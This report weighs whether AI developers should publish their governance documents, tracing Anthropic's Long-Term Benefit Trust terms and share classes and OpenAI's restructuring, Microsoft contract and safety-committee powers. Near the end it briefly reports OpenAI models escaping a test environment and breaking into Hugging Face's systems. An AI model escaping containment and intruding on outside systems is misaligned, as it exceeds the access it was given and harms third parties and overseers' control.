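# Should AI labs publish the full legal terms of their governance structures?

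## Which governance documents are public, and the case for and against publishing the rest

Governance documents are the legal texts that determine who controls a company, who can remove its directors and who can change those rules. At most companies, only investors and lawyers care about them. They have become a public concern at several developers of advanced AI because these companies ask for trust based partly on an unusual legal structure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points to its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, points to the nonprofit foundation that controls it.

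How much protection such a structure gives depends on its detailed terms. For example, a trust gives little protection against investors who can abolish it by a simple majority vote, but a good deal more if nearly all of them must agree. For years outsiders could not look up which terms applied. Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023 but did not file the contract behind it, the Trust Agreement, until October 26, 2026, when it submitted the papers for its stock market listing. OpenAI also kept important terms unpublished for long periods. This raises the question of whether companies that make such promises should publish the full text or whether a summary is enough.

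### Who can read which document

The easiest document to get is the certificate of incorporation, or charter, which a company files with a state when it is founded and whenever it changes the terms. The charter creates the classes of stock and sets which class elects which directors. Delaware, where Anthropic and most large American companies incorporate, sells copies to anyone, without needing the company's permission. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) used such copies to trace a change in Anthropic's stated mission. In 2021 the company promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; later versions of the charter replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity".

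A company can also use its charter to declare itself a public benefit corporation (PBC), as Anthropic has done. Under the Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. This duty is loose, because a director can meet it with any informed, disinterested decision that some person of sound judgment would approve. At least every two years, a PBC must report to its stockholders on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

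Almost every governance document below the charter is private by default. Bylaws set procedures for the board and stockholder meetings. A trust agreement sets the trustees' powers and how other people can change them. Voting agreements commit their signatories to vote in certain ways, and investor agreements can give investors vetoes or rights to information. A limited liability company, as OpenAI's for-profit arm once was, has an operating agreement instead of a charter and bylaws, and files only a brief certificate with Delaware. A report by a law firm the board hires to review a crisis can matter as much as these documents, and so can a commercial contract with a partner so important that its terms limit what the company can do.

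| Document | Who can read it while the company is private | What a stock market registration changes |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Anyone, from the state | The company attaches it as an exhibit |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, on a formal demand (Delaware § 220) | The company attaches them |
| Trust agreement | Its parties; also stockholders, if it is a voting trust (§ 218) | The company attaches it if it is a voting trust or a material contract |
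| Voting and investor agreements | Their parties; other stockholders in some cases (§ 220) | The company attaches those that define stockholders' rights or are material |
| Operating agreement | The company's members | The company attaches it if the registering company is itself an LLC |
| Board review | The board; stockholders in some cases (§ 220) | No specific duty to publish |
| Commercial contract | Its parties | The company attaches material ones, with redactions |

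Section 220 of the Delaware Code gives stockholders a limited right to inspect company records. A stockholder must make the demand under oath, in good faith and for a purpose reasonably related to being a stockholder. Concern about humanity's future would probably not be enough on its own. The records covered include the charter and any agreement it incorporates by reference, the bylaws, board minutes and papers that directors received before acting. The list does not mention trust agreements by name. To get a record that isn't listed, the stockholder has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is essential. The list dates from a 2025 amendment. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the amendment partly codified what courts already did but set firmer limits and raised the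 burden of proof. The company may also require confidentiality, so a stockholder who obtains a record may not be free to share it.

Section 218 gives broader access, letting every stockholder inspect voting trust agreements during business hours. But it deals with stockholders who place their shares with a trustee, and it is unclear whether it covers a body like Anthropic's Trust, which holds a class of stock the company created for it.

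American charities must disclose more. Under federal tax law, they must show the public, on request, their application for tax exemption, its supporting documents, and their three latest annual returns. This rule covers a nonprofit parent such as OpenAI's, but not the private contracts of the business under it.

A company must disclose much more when it registers shares for sale to the public. *Subpart 229.600*, the exhibit rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires it to file its charter, its bylaws, any voting trust agreement, and its material contracts outside the ordinary course of business. It may redact information in a material contract if the information is immaterial and of a kind the company actually treats as confidential. It must mark each redaction, and SEC staff can demand the full copy. The rules contain no such permission for charters, bylaws or voting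 trust agreements.

Anthropic's filing is an example of the redaction rule in use. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits and found large parts of the commercial agreements redacted, including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. The exhibits also include the trust and founder agreements, filed under the SEC's number for "additional exhibits" rather than its number for voting trusts.

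This disclosure depends on a company deciding to go public, and even then the text can come out late. Fortune (2026) reported on June 1 that Anthropic had filed confidentially, almost five months before the public could read the exhibits.

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice do not require AI developers to publish their charters, trust agreements or investor agreements, and neither will New York's RAISE Act when it takes effect. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires a "frontier AI framework" from large developers, which is a safety policy covering matters such as technical standards and risk thresholds. The framework must also describe internal governance practices, but only those that put the safety policy into effect. The EU code, which developers sign voluntarily, asks them to assign responsibility for risk inside the company and to publish, at most, summaries of their safety frameworks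 and model reports.

New York comes closest to requiring AI labs to disclose their governance terms. Its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York State's *General Business Law Section 1428* will require a large developer to file a disclosure statement with a state office and renew it at least every two years. The statement should include ownership information if the company is privately or closely held, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A list of owners is useful, but it does not show who can dismiss the board.

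### The case for publishing

A summary of a governance document can omit terms that readers need to judge it. Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, made this criticism of two summaries of the Trust, one by the company and one by lawyers who had helped draft it. The lawyers' summary, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), is careful and fairly detailed. It sets out several routes for amending the Trust's terms, including one that lets a supermajority of stockholders act without the trustees' consent, and explains that the required supermajority grows over time, but it does not give the percentage. A supermajority could mean two thirds or 95 percent, and a reader who does not know which applies, or how few investors hold the shares, cannot judge the safeguard.

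Commenters under the post were left to estimate the chance that the Trust was powerless, though a signed contract already set out its terms. Habryka thought readers should put the chance at probably more than 10 percent. Cullen, who defined "powerless" as easily blocked by investors, for instance by a simple majority, put it below 5 percent.

Vagueness can hurt the company too. The lawyers had written that certain long-standing stockholders could "enforce" the Trust, and Stein-Perlman listed this among the worrying facts but admitted not knowing what it meant. Campbell Hutcheson, another commenter, later offered a mundane explanation. A trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiaries, so someone else needs the power to hold the trustees to its terms. But Hutcheson could not tell whether that power included dissolving the Trust, which only the agreement could settle.

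Stein-Perlman also treated the silence as evidence, arguing that publishing strong terms would do Anthropic little harm, so the terms were probably weak. This argument is less convincing. Zachary Brown replied in the comments that the terms might be strong and that Anthropic might not want investors and staff to dwell on that. Six months earlier, OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. But Brown granted that the major investors had presumably seen the terms, which weakens his explanation. Stein-Perlman added that Anthropic's leaders sometimes boasted of how nervous the Trust made investors. Still, habit could explain the silence as well as weak terms could. Habryka reported that Anthropic's staff, as a general policy, did not clarify the company's commitments to outsiders. If so, its silence about the Trust is little evidence that the terms are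 weak.

Ozzie Gooen's version of the argument doesn't depend on guessing a company's motives. Gooen wrote that few governance structures work well and that outsiders can rarely tell which ones do. People should therefore expect little from a structure until they see good evidence that it works, even if the company would find that evidence hard to provide.

Another argument for publication is that the structure is meant to serve the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) argued that a company with that mission owes the public openness about who controls its models, and asked for both the Trust Agreement and a separate voting agreement. Anthropic's own reasoning supports this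 argument. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 announcement, justified the Trust on the grounds that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs it puts on them, while the general public cannot, yet the public had only a summary of the Trust's terms.

The complaint came from the financial press as well as safety campaigners. Four days before the filing, when Anthropic was already trying to attract stock market investors, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal piece that the Swiss magazine Bilanz ran in German, called the Trust opaque.

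### The case against, and for publishing part

Anthropic gave no reason in its announcement for leaving out the text, and the labs have argued very little in public against publishing. Most of the case against it is therefore reconstructed from what companies have written about their structures and from outsiders' guesses.

One argument against publishing is that companies need freedom to revise their governance, and this is the argument closest to what Anthropic itself has said. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment, wrote that it was not yet ready to hold it out as an example, and built in ways to change it because such things are rarely right the first time. A company might fear that a published text would be read as a promise and that any correction would look like a retreat. But companies often amend public charters, and loops noted that Anthropic had amended its own only weeks before.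 Publication would stop a company from revising its terms unnoticed, which is what critics want.

Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold some documents than others. Investors negotiate prices, vetoes and information rights on the understanding that rivals will not read them, and both Delaware's inspection rules and the SEC's redaction rule allow for this. But publishing the percentage of votes needed to end a trust seems unlikely to reveal any investor's secrets.

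Publishing the full terms could help a hostile investor, because a published supermajority threshold would show how many shares the investor needs. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, Ebenezer Dukakis imagined an activist who buys enough shares to reach the supermajority, replaces the managers with people who care only about profit, and sells once the price has risen. Dukakis was guessing at why the Trust's rules might require stockholders to have held their shares for some time, not arguing for secrecy. But anyone able to buy control of a leading AI company can also afford lawyers and could insist on seeing the terms before investing, so secrecy would mostly keep the terms from people who couldn't attempt such a takeover anyway.

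Another argument against publishing is that private companies do not ordinarily publish their shareholder agreements, and the law does not require them to. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), gave this as the reason it is so hard to know how well a company is governed. This is a fair defence of any one company until it cites its structure as grounds for public trust, which ordinary private companies seldom do.

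The strongest objection is that conduct matters more than text. OpenAI's board had the formal power to fire Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees. Written terms can also change under pressure. A scholar quoted in Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI, facing a difficult share sale, went back to the state attorneys general to ask them to modify the agreement behind its 2025 restructuring.

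All of that is a good reason to look beyond the legal terms, but not to withhold them, because the terms limit what even good trustees can do. A trustee's strength of character doesn't help if investors can lawfully remove that trustee the next day. Readers also need the old terms to notice that a company has changed them. Frazier's own doubt about who would have the final say on releasing a dangerous model came from reading Anthropic's prospectus and not finding an answer there.

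Stein-Perlman suggested that, short of full publication, Anthropic could release just the percentages or let an auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion of it. An audit would protect every commercial secret, but the public would have to trust the auditor, and would learn of later amendments only if the auditor reviewed the agreement again. Publishing the agreement with redactions and reasons for them looks better. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* already lets developers cut trade secrets and security details from safety documents, but they must describe what kind of material they cut and why, and keep the full version for five years. A lab could apply the same rule to its trust agreement without waiting for a stock market listing.

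## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust agreement, withheld from 2023 and filed in 2026

Until the filing, the fullest public description of the Trust's design was the 2023 summary by Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped draft its terms.

### How the Trust works

The Trust's power comes from Class T, a special class of shares that Anthropic issued to the trustees. The company's charter lets whoever holds these shares elect some of its directors, but the shares carry almost no claim on profits. In 2023 the trustees could elect one of five directors. That number was due to rise to two and then to three, a majority, as time passed or as the company raised enough money. The shares also entitle the trustees to advance notice of certain major decisions.

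Five trustees decide how to use the shares. Anthropic chose the first five. According to the lawyers' account, the trustees then choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive, and each serves a one-year term. They can ask the company for information that is reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information.

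The Trust Agreement lets the company enforce the Trust. It also lets groups of stockholders do so if they have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues did not specify the required stake or holding period.

The lawyers described three ways to change the Trust's terms. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, which happened in November 2024. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could change the terms alone, even if every trustee objected. They called this override a "failsafe" for investors and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

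They also said that the same amendment procedures applied to the Trust Agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. This was a useful clue because the charter was public.

### What the charter showed in 2024

Zach Stein-Perlman's first post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, asked Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, to report whether and when the Trust had elected directors, and to commit to announcing any change in its powers. Stein-Perlman objected to the secrecy but did not ask for a stronger Trust, and accepted that someone else might need power over it in case the trustees did something illegitimate. Even an unused override can matter, because trustees who know that stockholders can abolish the Trust may avoid upsetting them.

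Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced that the Trust had elected Jay Kreps, a technology executive, to the board. The election had been planned for September 2023. According to a press article that Stein-Perlman quoted in the comments, a company representative said that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares, so they would not count toward any supermajority. Readers had worried most about those two investors, but they still did not know who held the voting shares.

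Stein-Perlman then obtained the charter and its earlier versions from Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the thresholds for changing the parts of the charter that protect the Trust. Until November 2025, a change needed one of two things:

- 75 percent of all votes, leaving out the Trust's own; or
- a majority in each of three groups, namely the founders' voting common stock, the Series A preferred stock sold to early investors, and the rest of the voting preferred stock.

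In November 2025 the first figure rose to 85 percent. The alternative became 75 percent of the founders' stock, half of the Series A, and 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock.

"Supermajority" is a fair description of 75 or 85 percent of all votes, but not of the alternative that applied until November 2025, which required only simple majorities of the founders and of two groups of investors. Readers could not have inferred this alternative from the summaries.

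However, the charter also required at least 75 percent of the directors to approve the change. On a board of five that means four directors, so once the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three had to agree. The trustees can also remove directors they have elected, which made it very hard to weaken the Trust through the charter against the trustees' will.

The Trust Agreement was the weak point because, if stockholders could rewrite it by themselves, they might change how trustees are chosen or what trustees may do with their shares without amending the charter. AI Lab Watch noticed that Anthropic's public description of the override did not match the charter, because it described stockholders acting without the trustees' consent and did not mention a board vote. The description made more sense if it referred to the Trust Agreement. If Morley and colleagues were right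 that the procedures matched, the agreement's threshold was probably also 75 percent, rising to 85, though this is inferred from two other documents.

Even 85 percent is hard to interpret without a list of who holds the votes. Anyone with more than 15 percent can block such a change, so the threshold protects the Trust well if a holder of that size supports it, but badly if a few like-minded investors hold nearly all the votes. Stein-Perlman called the threshold "pretty low" until November 2025 and declined to judge it after that. The post reported no major problem in the charter and described this as slightly good news, but warned that its author lacked the legal background to spot a well-hidden loophole.

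### The last months before the filing

The uncertainty lasted into 2026. In June, Fortune described a Harvard Law paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of investors could end the Trust.

On October 7, loops read the latest charter and found no provision that would let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the Trust without its consent had to be in the Trust Agreement.

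The charter also mentioned a second unpublished contract, a Voting Agreement, and implied that the Trust was a party to it. loops thought this contract might require the Trust to elect directors in certain ways. If so, the trustees would have less freedom to choose directors than the charter suggested, and publishing the Trust Agreement alone would not show how independent they were.

The charter was more useful on the state of the board. The board had grown to seven seats, four of which belonged to the Trust, but one of those four had been empty since Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could generally cast the deciding vote in a tie. The Trust had a majority of the seats, but its directors could still lose a vote. The trustees could have fixed this at any time by filling the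 vacancy. No secret clause was involved, but a public document helps only if someone reads it closely.

loops wanted both agreements published at once but thought a delay of a month or two, until the stock market filing, would not be too bad. Anthropic filed the Trust Agreement nineteen days later.

There is no sign that Anthropic had voluntarily released the text before the filing. On October 22, the Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Securities law prompted the disclosure, but it is less clear that the law required this particular document. Anthropic filed it among its "additional exhibits", and Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2.

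### What the filing changed

The filing revealed an old arrangement and introduced a new one, which gives the founders control of most stockholder votes. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported the plan in September, along with a class of employee stock that would break ties on some issues. The prospectus, the part of the registration statement written for investors, sets out five classes of stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how several of them work.

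| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |
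| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

General matters include the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. The 50.1 percent stays the same no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other stock. It ends once the number of founders remaining in their jointly owned company, originally seven, has been below three for 90 days.

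*Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) describes the same five-class structure after Anthropic set its share price on November 18. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the sale had closed.

The table below lists the critics' questions and the answers now available. The last column relies on the prospectus and published accounts of the filing, not on the clauses of Exhibit 99.1 on amendment, enforcement and the removal of trustees.

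| Critics' question | Answer in the 2024 charter | Answer after the 2026 filing |
|---|---|---|
| How large a majority can override the trustees? | For charter changes, 75% of votes, later 85%, or set shares of three groups; also 75% of the board | The percentage is a matter for Exhibit 99.1 |
| Who holds the votes? | No answer | Founders 50.1% and Class A 49.9% on general matters |
| Who can enforce the Trust? | No answer | The company and long-standing stockholders, by the lawyers' 2023 account; the required stake is a matter for Exhibit 99.1 |
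| Who chooses and removes trustees? | No answer | The trustees choose their successors, by the same account; removal is a matter for Exhibit 99.1 |
| How many directors does the Trust elect? | Two of five from July 2024, three from November | Four of seven |
| What is still redacted or unfiled? | The Trust Agreement and Voting Agreement were both unpublished | Commercial figures are redacted; Rijo lists no exhibit called a voting agreement |

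The Voting Agreement that loops asked for may have ended with the listing, or its terms may have moved elsewhere. Rijo's list does include a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement. It also includes two contracts that permanently give Dario Amodei the voting rights to shares owned by two charities. Critics had not known to ask about these contracts, and a list of stockholders would have shown the charities as separate owners.

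The prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The Wall Street Journal article had said the trustees could block important decisions, but without that authority they have to do so mainly through the directors they elect.

This makes the choice of trustees important. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains from those first five. Lichtenberg names three other current trustees: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat is empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former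 California Supreme Court justice whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, is no longer on the list.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Stein-Perlman had raised a similar worry in the comments on the first post in 2024, after two trustees with AI safety backgrounds, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, stepped down. Publishing the full agreement can't settle that concern, which is about who the trustees are.

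### Who would have to agree to end the Trust now

Suppose some stockholders want to abolish the Trust, the trustees refuse, and the old charter's threshold of 85 percent of all votes applies to the new share structure. The filed agreement may set a different requirement, but the old one shows how the listing changed the balance of power.

Public investors could not do it alone even if they voted unanimously, because all the Class A shares together have 49.9 percent of the general votes, far short of what is needed. Amazon and Google could not add votes, because their Class N stock has none. If they sold that stock to an unaffiliated buyer, it would generally become Class A stock, but the buyer would have the votes.

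The founders could not do it alone either. In addition to their 50.1 percent, they would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes. By Lichtenberg's figures, they already own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company, but they would still need the support of many other stockholders. Under the earlier 75 percent threshold, they would have needed about half of the Class A votes.

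A majority of the founders decides how to vote their 50.1 percent, so while all seven remain, four can direct it. If no majority can agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. A change could therefore still pass if the founders were divided, but it would need 85 percent support from the public.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the founders don't need to win over public investors, and the hard part is getting enough of the employees' Class E votes.

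The other evidence makes this reading plausible but does not prove it. The prospectus confirms that Class E votes only on a few matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. The Trust's survival would be an obvious one to include. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. That could mean a joint vote of founders and employees, or it could mean that others must also consent. If the reading is correct, how much protection remains depends on the share of Class E votes required.

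Employees could be a check on the founders. Many may have joined because of the company's mission, and their consent would be worth little to the founders if it were automatic. But they also work for the founders, who would be asking for that consent, and Rijo reports that they lose their voting stock if they join a competitor. In 2023, OpenAI's staff revolted against the board and helped bring Altman back. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, employees might well side with the founders against the trustees.

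Anthropic has planned for what happens if the Trust loses its stock. According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic explains such provisions in the prospectus as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even then, directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That is a much weaker safeguard than an outside body that can replace them, because directors of a public benefit corporation have wide discretion in balancing its purposes.

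On the record so far, the critics were right that the summaries left out terms that determine how effective the Trust is, including the route through three simple majorities. Stein-Perlman's further inference, that Anthropic was probably hiding weak terms, looks too strong for the charter, where the company's description of large and growing supermajorities was accurate but incomplete. The filing has also changed the concern. In 2024 the fear was that profit-seeking investors could override the trustees. After the listing, outside investors would struggle to do that without the founders, who created the Trust and are now best placed to overrule it.

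## OpenAI's operating agreement, board review, Microsoft contract and restructuring terms

OpenAI's terms have become public in parts, unlike Anthropic's Trust Agreement, which came out all at once in a stock market filing. State attorneys general published some of OpenAI's terms, journalists obtained others, and directors testified in court about how a few of them work.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it launched a for-profit arm to raise money from investors while the nonprofit stayed in charge. A recapitalization in October 2025 turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company but has narrower powers than before.

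### The nonprofit's papers and the operating agreement

For years, OpenAI's nonprofit stated in its tax filings that any member of the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules on request. WIRED asked for them in December 2023, a month after the board fired Altman. The magazine reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had said its policy had changed and had sent only a financial statement that left out most of its operations. Federal disclosure rules for charities did not require OpenAI to send more.

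The main document for OpenAI's for-profit arm was its operating agreement, which capped how much each investor could earn. Any profit above the caps was to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI announced in 2019 that its first investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, but it did not publish the agreement.

In 2025, OpenAI decided to abolish the caps and give the nonprofit shares instead. An open letter that August asked the company to release the operating agreement so the public could see what the nonprofit was giving up. OpenAI completed the exchange two months later. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, noted that the company still had not disclosed the details of the caps.

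OpenAI has also disclosed only part of what the Foundation received in exchange. The Foundation got 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose how many more shares, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Foundation got a fair price. The coalition also worried about safety, because the warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to favor speed.

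Officials did look at the numbers. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year, for which the attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis. The review resembles the audit that Stein-Perlman suggested for Anthropic. It also has the weakness of any audit, because the announcement gave the attorney general's conclusion without Moelis's figures.

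### The WilmerHale review

After Altman returned, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his firing. According to a short summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety.

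Critics called for OpenAI to publish the full findings, but it has released only the summary. It is unclear whether WilmerHale wrote a full report. If the firm reported only orally, a rule requiring companies to publish their board reviews would have made no difference unless it also required written findings.

The missing detail still matters, because a board can only use its powers well if managers tell it what is going on. The old board had accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it, as Stokel-Walker recalls, and the summary does not let a reader judge how far that communication had failed. A stock market listing would not necessarily make the missing detail public.

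### The Microsoft contract and the AGI clause

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, and the contract between them set out what Microsoft could do with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI long told the public that its nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman repeated this to the US Senate in 2023. The contract supported the promise by excluding AGI from Microsoft's rights, so OpenAI could in principle decide not to commercialize it.

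The effect of the AGI limit on Microsoft's rights depended on how the contract defined AGI, and the contract was private. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test: OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's public definition gave no indication of this test. A system might outperform most human workers long before it could generate that much profit, and Microsoft would keep its rights in the meantime.

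OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms with the recapitalization. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware and its position as exclusive cloud provider, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An independent panel of experts would verify AGI, but the companies did not announce who would choose the panel or what test it would apply.

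The announcement was enough to show the largest change, that Microsoft's rights would no longer exclude AGI. Not For Private Gain called the end of nonprofit governance of AGI "a poignant loss", though it conceded that such governance might be hard to reconcile with a stock market listing. Readers would need the contract itself for details such as the choice of panel and the definition it applies.

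If OpenAI lists its shares, SEC rules would probably require it to file the Microsoft contract, though it could redact parts. It would probably redact the prices. Redacting the definition of AGI would be harder to justify, because a definition that changes a major partner's rights looks material.

### What the attorneys general published

OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education, with no more control over the business than a minority stockholder has. In April 2025 former employees, nonprofit law scholars and others signed an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. In June two watchdog groups opened The OpenAI Files, an online archive whose subjects included the directors' outside business interests.

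The attorneys general had powers that the critics lacked. Both supervise charities, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In May, after both had pressed it, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The two offices spent the following months negotiating conditions, and in October they published them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a six-page agreement that OpenAI signed, and Delaware issued a similar Statement of No Objection. The main terms are these:

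- The Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
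- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself, or to create most kinds of new stock that vote on directors.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a material cut in its own rights.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The second of these is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance competing interests, but it applies only to safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticized it for leaving out other decisions where money and mission conflict, such as lobbying.

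In the first term, the word "sole" covers appointing directors but not removing them. The coalition found that the company's new charter also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Someone who read only the attorneys general's conditions could easily miss this.

Investors would find that power hard to use at present. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against them, they would need about 90 percent of all the other shares. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 15 percent, they would need only about 78 percent of the rest. Investors also could not choose the replacement. But directors may still hesitate to anger people who can dismiss them, as critics had said of Anthropic's trustees.

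The committee's power to halt a release is harder to assess, because its limits depend on documents that OpenAI has not published. California's memorandum refers to a written consent of September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. The memorandum also requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. OpenAI must show this contract to the attorney general but need not publish it. A third document, the Support and Services Agreement, requires the company to give the Foundation staff and technology free of charge. OpenAI still had not published any of the three when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed its compliance in September.

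An incident in the summer of 2026 showed why the missing text matters. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Employees had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier, patched a server that the agents had crashed, and resumed testing three days after the crash. The memorandum's reference to "model development and deployment" suggests that the decision to resume could have needed the committee's approval, but OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

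As of September, the current version of OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, predated the restructuring and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. According to Stokel-Walker, the framework leaves ordinary release decisions to the chief executive or someone designated to act in their place.

Even if OpenAI published every document, there would still be doubts about the people using these powers. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they oversee themselves. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, thinks the settlement offers stronger protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The conditions gave OpenAI a year to find a second Foundation director who, like the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico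 Kolter, has no seat on the company's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the safety specialists who had left Anthropic's Trust. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

The conditions also call for a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but that board decides who is independent. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors who run companies that are its customers. Publishing its conflict-of-interest policy would help outsiders judge such appointments. WIRED asked for the policy in 2023, and Not For Private Gain found its details still undisclosed.

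Journalists had no more success with questions about the new structure. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence that it had done so emerged in court seven months later.

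### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million before falling out with its leaders. His lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he sought up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the reversal of the recapitalization.

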